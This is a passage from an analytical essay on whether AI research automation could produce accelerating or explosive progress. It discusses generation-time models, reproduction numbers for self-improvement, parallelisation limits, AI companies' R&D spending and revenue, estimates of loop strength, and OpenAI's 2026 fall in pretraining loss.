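The shortage of computing power for experiments, discussed in the previous section, could be a more serious limit. In the extreme case, every researcher needs a fixed amount of hardware for experiments, and better software does not reduce it. Once AI labour is abundant, only hardware limits research, and software grows at r · g_C instead of r · g_C ÷ (1 − r). With an r of 0.8 and hardware doubling every year, software growth falls from four doublings a year to 0.8. Progress is still steady, but it fades if hardware stops growing. The shortage therefore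 weakens the case for acceleration much more than the case for a steady rate.

AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. As with the chip project in the previous section, most of the cost soon comes from the part that AI can't speed up. If that part starts as half of the computing needed for training, overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

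In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument from experience. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score is not always more useful. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier movement to automate the design of AI models, attracted immense hype but did not change researchers' jobs. He expects very rapid progress in 2026 but thinks the overall trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

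These are good reasons to expect obstacles, but AI could overcome some of them. Current systems can write code and propose experiments, whereas AutoML searched through options that people had specified. METR's researchers consider several ways in which an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and computing. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

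### Generation time

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. They have to finish a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, all future doublings take two years in total. Growth is then hyperbolic, and technology reaches infinity at the end of those two years. But if the doublings take a year, six months, four months, three months and so on, with the nth taking 1/n of a year, their total time has no limit, so technology stays finite at every date.

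The equation from the first section in which the rate of progress is A times the logarithm of A produces this kind of growth. According to Ord, this might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But only a narrow range of equations produces such growth, and rising difficulty or crowding could easily move progress outside that range. The case above in which r is exactly one and hardware doubles every year is another example. If λ is one, software's growth rate then doubles every year, which is very fast but never infinite.

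This kind of growth becomes much more likely if each generation takes time. Suppose each takes a year and squares the technology level, so that A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million. A is still finite after any number of years, because only finitely many generations have passed and each made a finite improvement, whereas in the continuous equation, progress proportional to A² makes A infinite at a finite date.

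The table shows how the result depends on both the improvement in each generation and its length.

| Improvement per generation | Length of successive generations | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold each time | 1 year each | steady exponential |
| 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold, … | 1 year each | accelerates, never infinite |
| 2-fold each time | 12, 6, 4, 3, … months | accelerates, never infinite |
| 2-fold each time | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … months | infinite after two years |
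| 2-fold each time | shrinking to a minimum of 3 months | accelerates, then steady exponential |

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all future generations add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an infinite amount. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and growth reaches infinity within it even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

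This second example also shows that a singularity doesn't imply rapid growth. The singularity would take about a hundred years to arrive, and A would stay small for nearly all of that time, while the first loop would produce extremely large numbers within two years. The first would clearly matter more to anyone worried about the pace of AI. Ord similarly points out that steady growth can be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

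In this analysis, chip speed still reaches infinity in a finite time if the engineers run on their own chips, because each generation is shorter than the last. Ray Solomonoff published much the same model in 1985, with a first doubling of two years and infinity after four. But reaching infinity requires every part of a generation to speed up. If 15 of the first 18 months are thinking and the other three are factory work that cannot go faster, the doublings would take 18, 10.5, 6.8 and 4.9 months, and eventually a little over three months each. Growth would accelerate at first and then become steady again at about six times the original rate.

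Ord finds such a minimum very likely. Some loops take decades, such as developing the next kind of chip-printing machine, and others take months, such as improving how developers train a model. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this is only a small part of AI research, and its benefits would soon run out if the model stayed the same. AI progress might therefore go through four phases. It would grow exponentially at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the generations, return to exponential growth at machine speed, and level off near some limit.

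A minimum generation time makes the second phase exponential only if each generation also improves the technology by the same percentage. If r is above one, AI researchers multiply faster than research gets harder, so each generation brings a larger percentage improvement than the last, and growth accelerates even if every generation takes three months. If r is below one, the improvements shrink unless hardware grows. Ord's argument is therefore strong evidence against a singularity at a finite date, but it doesn't by itself show that growth would be steady.

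It also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Suppose a system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the continuous equation, this would look like hyperbolic growth. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, growth would never reach infinity at a finite date. Short-run measurements can't show which path AI is on, so Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

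### When improvements reproduce

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic. It compares how much a small improvement speeds up further research with how much harder the improvement makes that research:

reproduction number = χ · a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. A fraction χ (chi) of the potential gain survives testing and reaches the next system. If AI does all the research, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the reproduction number is χ · r. If only half of the potential gain reaches the next system, r has to exceed two before improvements amplify themselves.

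More money or computing can speed up progress without changing the loop's reproduction number. A company could therefore improve its AI very quickly with a reproduction number below the threshold of one, or make ordinary-looking progress with a number above it. In Burtsev's model, the time it takes to develop a new system also limits how fast improvements can compound. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can double no faster than about once every ten months, however much the company spends.

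The reproduction number can also fall as technology advances. In Burtsev's illustrative scenario, progress has a limit at 1, and the difficulty of research rises as 2 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the current level. If the realised gain χ · a stays at 5, the reproduction number is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway to the limit and 0.5 at a level of 0.8. It drops below the threshold of 1 when the level passes 0.6, and acceleration gives way to fading. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away and start another period of acceleration.

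Several companies can also be above the threshold together when none is above it alone. For example, suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through publications, shared tools or people changing jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would wrongly conclude that progress could not sustain itself.

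### Limits to parallel research

If the number of AI researchers grows quickly, companies may run out of ways to use them all at once. Lambert argues in Interconnects that a human researcher can get a lot of help from three or four AI agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem, and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, adding workers can never make it more than ten times as fast.

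Some research has to wait for the results of earlier research, so at any given time there is a limit to how much people or machines can usefully do at once. The crowding exponent λ does not capture this limit. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would still make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many engineers worked on a robot factory today, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some changes before they could plan the next. Better tools raise the limit. A good simulator, for instance, would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once.

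Growth after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In Trammell's analysis, progress explodes as in the usual models if the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology, progress also explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it rise indefinitely.

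A rising ceiling on research input can produce a steady rate of improvement even when r is above one. Suppose r is 2 and the ceiling rises 20% a year for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Once there are more AI researchers than companies can use, research input grows 20% a year and software 40%, whereas without the ceiling growth would keep accelerating. But the ceiling may not rise independently of AI progress, because raising it is a research problem that AI systems could also work on.

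AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but points out that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum physics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. It is hard to tell from past data when adding researchers stops helping, because research has usually had too few people to reach that point. Researchers could look for it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

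### Holding the rate steady on purpose

People could also keep the rate steady by changing how much they invest, as Intel may have done when it adjusted its research spending to keep up with Moore's Law. In the L = C · A model, software grows at a chosen rate g_A if research hardware grows at

g_C = g_A · (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 0.5, hardware has to grow as fast as software for software to improve at a steady rate. If r is 2, hardware has to shrink half as fast as software grows, so a company would have to halve its research hardware every two years for its software to keep doubling once a year.

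With an r of 2, a constant research share would not keep software progress steady. If the company's total hardware doubled every year and it started by using 50% of it for research, it would have to cut that share to 18% after one year, 6% after two and 2% after three to keep progress steady. In Jones's account of American growth, by contrast, the research share had to keep rising to hold growth steady.

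Few companies would choose to keep improvement steady while their competitors accelerated, so it would probably take an agreement or a law. Ord mentions monthly limits on increases in AI capabilities, and compulsory pauses when capabilities reach certain levels. A limit of 5% a month would allow growth of about 80% a year. A compulsory wait between generations would be easier to check but less reliable, because it would limit how often systems improve but not by how much. If each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the last, progress would still accelerate.

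A speed limit also needs a reliable measure of capability. Ord warns that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For instance, the average time between a system's errors becomes infinite when the system stops making errors on a particular set of tasks, even if it lacks abilities that those tasks don't test. A limit based on this measure could stop harmless progress, and one based on too narrow a measure could miss dangerous progress.

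The first nuclear reactor shows that people can control a loop above the threshold if its generations are slow enough. Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in 1942 until each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared with a delay. Without them, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second, too fast to control by hand. Fermi had also calculated in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining, which nobody can yet do for AI.

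## What AI companies' spending and progress show

AI companies do not yet spend a constant share of their revenue on research. OpenAI spends more on research than it earns, and investors pay the difference. Anthropic comes closer to covering its costs from revenue, but its revenue has grown so fast that spending any fixed share of it on research would have meant enormous increases in the research budget. To estimate how strong the feedback loop in AI is, we have to separate customer-funded research from investor-funded research, and then work out how much AI itself contributes.

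### Who pays for the research

OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on R&D in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about $5.7 billion, according to the article *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* on the Chinese business site Huxiu (张, 2026). It therefore spent about 150% of its revenue on R&D, compared with 18% for American chip companies in 2025. Serving customers used 61% of the revenue. The remaining $2.2 billion of gross profit covered about a quarter of the R&D spending, and investors had to pay for the rest.

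Operating losses give a rough idea of how this has changed. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) puts the company's 2025 spending at $34 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue was about 50% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

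| OpenAI | Revenue | Operating loss | Total spending | Part covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $21bn | $34bn | 38% |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.7bn | $9.3bn | $15bn | 38% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7bn | $10.1–12.3bn | $17–19bn | 35–40% |
| Third quarter 2026 | about $10bn | $10.9bn | about $21bn | about 48% |

Huxiu and Landymore give different losses for the second quarter. Operating costs can include items that need no cash, such as pay in company shares, so investors may have had to contribute less than the amount of the losses. The third-quarter improvement is only one data point.

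Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*) to $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's filing for its stock market listing that it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Up to that point, customers had paid for nearly all of its research. Costs then jumped, and the company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

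Both companies have also promised to buy far more computing than they can currently afford. OpenAI has committed to about $665 billion of purchases by 2030, and Anthropic to roughly $800 billion. At their third-quarter rates, these sums equal about 17 years of OpenAI's revenue and 12 years of Anthropic's.

Such commitments make a constant share hard to maintain, because the company owes the same amount even if revenue falls short of expectations. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A research budget of $35 billion would be 50% of the higher figure but 70% of the lower one.

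Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that their budgets depend mostly on what investors expect. Better models can therefore increase research spending before they bring in any revenue, by making investors more optimistic. This loop can both run and reverse much faster than the revenue loop, because investors can change their minds in a week, whereas customers seldom all leave at once.

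### If outside funding stopped

Suppose OpenAI had lost all outside funding after the first quarter of 2026 and had spent its entire gross profit, the most it could have afforded, on R&D from then on. This would have left nothing for sales or administration. R&D spending would have fallen from about 150% of revenue to 39% and stayed at that share. In dollars, it would have dropped from $8.6 billion a quarter to $2.2 billion. The table shows how spending would then have grown.

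| Revenue growth | Quarterly R&D after one year | After three years | Time until R&D returns to $8.6bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | $2.9bn | $4.8bn | 5.2 years |
| Doubling every year | $4.4bn | $17.6bn | 2.0 years |
| Tripling every year | $6.6bn | $59bn | 1.2 years |

If the price of research stays the same, research input follows the same path. The cut would slow progress sharply at first. If λ is one, software efficiency that had been tripling every year would grow by only about 32% a year right after the cut. If λ is 0.5, it would grow by 74% a year, because the company would lose its least productive research first.

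After that, research input would grow exactly as fast as revenue. At the recent pace of revenue growth, losing investors would set OpenAI back little more than a year. But OpenAI could hardly keep tripling its revenue if investors kept funding its competitors and its own models fell behind. If every AI company lost its funding at once, none would fall behind the others, and revenue growth would depend on how much more customers would pay for better AI.

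### Experiments and final training runs

Most of the computing that AI companies use for R&D goes into experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D computing for the final training runs behind its public models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models.

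Experiments count as research input in the equation for progress because they lead to better methods, which a company can use in every later model. A final training run applies existing methods to make one model, so it is closer to production than to research.

The split matters because a company can make a much better model without spending more. If it raises the share for final runs from 10% to 20%, it doubles the computing behind its next model and cuts its experiments by only a ninth. It can double the share just twice more, to 40% and then 80%. A sudden improvement in a company's models may therefore come from a change in the split, which the company can't keep repeating.

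Companies also use more and more computing to run AI systems that help with the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI values the help, but it doesn't show how much faster its research goes. If AI labour can't replace experiments, the additional AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computing. Whitfill and Wu got conflicting answers about whether it can from their data on four AI companies.

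### How far spending can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach 10% of today's world GDP in a little over four years and all of it in less than six and a half.

Basil Halperin describes this limit as running out of GDP. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also consider it in their work on how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress. Once companies' revenue stops growing faster than the economy, research spending that is a constant share of that revenue cannot grow faster than the economy either, whatever the share is.

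Cheaper computing would still allow some growth after that. If spending grows 3% a year, in line with GDP, and the price of computing falls 30% a year, the amount of computing grows 47% a year. The world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If growth in research input slowed to the same extent, software would still improve exponentially in the long run, but each doubling would take about three times as long.

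The limit would move if AI made the economy itself grow much faster, but there is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would barely help the economy support spending that triples every year.

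Local opposition could slow spending earlier. Companies cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to *The Economist*. That $85 billion is about 6% of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend on computing, so opposition would have to grow a lot to become the main constraint.

Slower growth in computing would do more damage if better methods work only on large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation

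C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing available for training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 then achieves nothing until the company has more computing. In this case, even a fully automated research staff could not keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips.

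But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more computing power every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work for models of the size they can already train. The historical pattern may therefore exaggerate how much progress depends on growing computing power.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

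The previous section showed that, once AI does all the research and hardware is fixed, software progress fades if the returns to research, r, are below one and accelerates if they are above one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The same method applied to Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips gives an r of five.

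Researchers measure software efficiency by comparing how much computing models from different years need to reach the same level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for pretraining falls 3-fold each year. Estimates that include the later stages of training range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

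Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on many combinations of the two and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

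Research input is harder to measure. At the leading companies, staff has grown two- to threefold a year and computing slightly more than threefold. The table shows the value of r that each estimate of efficiency implies.

| Efficiency gain per year | r if research input doubles every year | r if research input triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
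| 1.9-fold (data and recipes, small models) | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, 2024 estimate) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages, lower estimate) | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages, higher estimate) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

These values lie on both sides of one, so they don't show whether a fully automated loop would fade or accelerate. The ratio also equals r only when growth is steady. If research input has recently started to grow faster, software progress has not yet caught up, and the ratio is lower than r. If companies are using an input that the estimates leave out, such as the fast-growing use of AI researchers, the ratio is higher than r.

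Software research seems to get harder as it advances, which means β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) for evidence of this from the history of software and AI algorithms. But a positive β isn't enough to determine whether r is above one, because r also depends on λ.

Patel and Han's result matters for forecasts because some improvements in data may happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining text is one of these, since a company can't remove the worst text twice. They expect data for the later stages of training to be easier to keep producing, and AI systems could help to produce it.

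### How strong the loop was in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI does all the research. They estimate how strong the loop is now by multiplying three factors:

r × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency)

The product is the loop strength, excluding the revenue loop. Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

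For the first factor, they divide threefold efficiency growth by threefold growth in research input, which gives an r of one. They take the third factor from past data on training, in which a model's score rises by 6.5 points when the computing used to train it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better software has the same effect as more computing, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

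They know least about the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, meaning each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points. Those points double research effort, which eventually doubles efficiency again.

They then estimate the actual loop strength. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

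A loop strength of 0.56 is below one, but in the long run it more than doubles the rate of progress that people and growing hardware would produce on their own.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey of technical workers, estimates ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the figure for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly above twofold, because they merge eight times as much code per day as before.

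Research also speeds up by less than researchers do. In an older estimate, salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers' work makes up a third of research effort, quadrupling their productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

The next table combines these possibilities with different values of r.

| Increase in research effort over 16 points | Loop strength if r = 0.83 | If r = 1 | If r = 2.1 |
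|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop is above one only under the most favourable combination, so the conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration looks fairly robust, though it depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year while research input triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%.

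The contribution per point may also have risen recently, which an average over all 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing, the last eight would have produced the whole fourfold gain at about 17% each, which is above the threshold even with an r of one. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution per point has been rising, and do not rule out that it will soon be large enough. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

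### Adding revenue to the estimate

The September calibration leaves out revenue because Cunningham and colleagues expect the revenue loop to be slower. Leaving it out could change the result for a company that reinvests a constant share of its revenue. Their more general condition adds the loops together and shows how large that change would be.

Suppose each ECI point raises a company's revenue by 5%, and the company spends constant shares of revenue on computing for training and for research. Larger training runs then add 6.5 × 5%, or 0.33, to the loop strength. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort and r is one, more computing for research adds another 0.22. Adding the 0.56 from the calibration brings the total to 1.1, so progress would accelerate. Using the lower estimate of 0.19 instead of 0.56, the total would be 0.73 and progress would fade without outside growth.

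A figure of 5% per point is plausible but uncertain. If AI companies' revenue tripled while their models gained 16 points, revenue grew by about 7% per point. Some of that growth would have happened with the old models, as more businesses learned to use them. A single company's revenue growth also overstates the effect, because some of it comes from customers taken from competitors. As with chips, reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

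Companies take time to turn revenue into computing power, since they have to build data centres and wait for chips. Acceleration could therefore be slow at first even if the total is above one. The total would also fall as companies approached the spending limits described above, because their revenue would then respond less and less to better models.

### OpenAI's research agents

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well its AI agents do research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the following estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help.

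| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents could do much more of the company's research in October than in March. This is evidence of a stronger loop because it directly concerns the second factor in the calibration. The agents' abilities were still uneven, with a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

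The effect on research as a whole is probably much smaller than a doubling. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks of two to four hours, agents do their part instantly, and people do everything else at the old speed. The project would go 1.3 times as fast as without agents if they did 23% of the tasks, and 1.85 times as fast if they did 46%. The improvement from March to October would therefore speed up research by about 43%.

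At the threshold of 15% per point, a 43% gain would require models to improve by only about 2.3 ECI points. At the pace of the 16-point gain between Claude models, that would take less than three months, and OpenAI had seven months. By this rough calculation, the loop became stronger but stayed below the threshold. The calculation leaves out agents' help on tasks they can't finish alone and the time people spend checking their work. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use because research has many potential bottlenecks.

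### Faster growth in capabilities

General measures of AI ability have also started rising faster, but the first acceleration came too early for AI researchers to have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems with strict limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration.

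*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's ongoing series of short posts, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with research, but if each company doubled its speed only once, Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training methods a year after OpenAI. The faster progress would then reflect a new method that each company can introduce only once.

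dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a mixed explanation for Anthropic after redrawing METR's graph of its scores. The data fit a jump with the arrival of the company's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would be a one-time gain, while the steeper slope could come from using Mythos in research. It could equally come from more computing. As METR (2026) explains, we can attribute an acceleration to AI only after estimating what human researchers and additional training computing contributed.

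### The fall in pretraining loss

The sharpest acceleration appears in data that OpenAI published on November 22, 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a common measure of progress for AI companies. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token at each position in a text, then average the results. A lower loss means better predictions.

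GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric average) probability that the models gave the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

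Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If each doubling of computing multiplied by software efficiency lowers loss by the same amount, OpenAI would have gone from, say, one doubling a year to seven, which is a 128-fold increase each year. AI agents that make research perhaps twice as fast can't explain such a change by themselves.

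The comparison looks less extreme over a longer period. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. The slope before 2026 is low because pretraining had stalled. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The company's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training.

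gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden improvement was mostly a backlog. OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all that work at once and use the much greater computing power it had acquired in the meantime. For example, if research would normally have lowered loss by 0.05 a year but none of it reached the models for three years, an improvement of 0.15 would have been waiting. That is the whole difference between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76.

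This seems the best explanation of the timing, and it combines a one-time gain with more spending. AI may also have helped to solve the problems or to use the backlog faster. OpenAI's graph shows dates but not the computing used for each model, so Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against computing. We would need that plot to tell how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better methods.

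Part of the change may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, and the company admits that the sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase calls possible but unlikely.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But loss also does not measure much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore not have slowed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

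The next models should help show whether the acceleration came from a backlog or a lasting change. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the 2026 rate, 14 months at the average rate since 2022, and more than three years at the old rate. If the backlog explains most of the acceleration, the fall in loss should slow well before it reaches 0.69. If the fall continues at the 2026 rate, OpenAI would still have to publish how much computing it used before anyone could attribute the fall to the loop rather than the budget.
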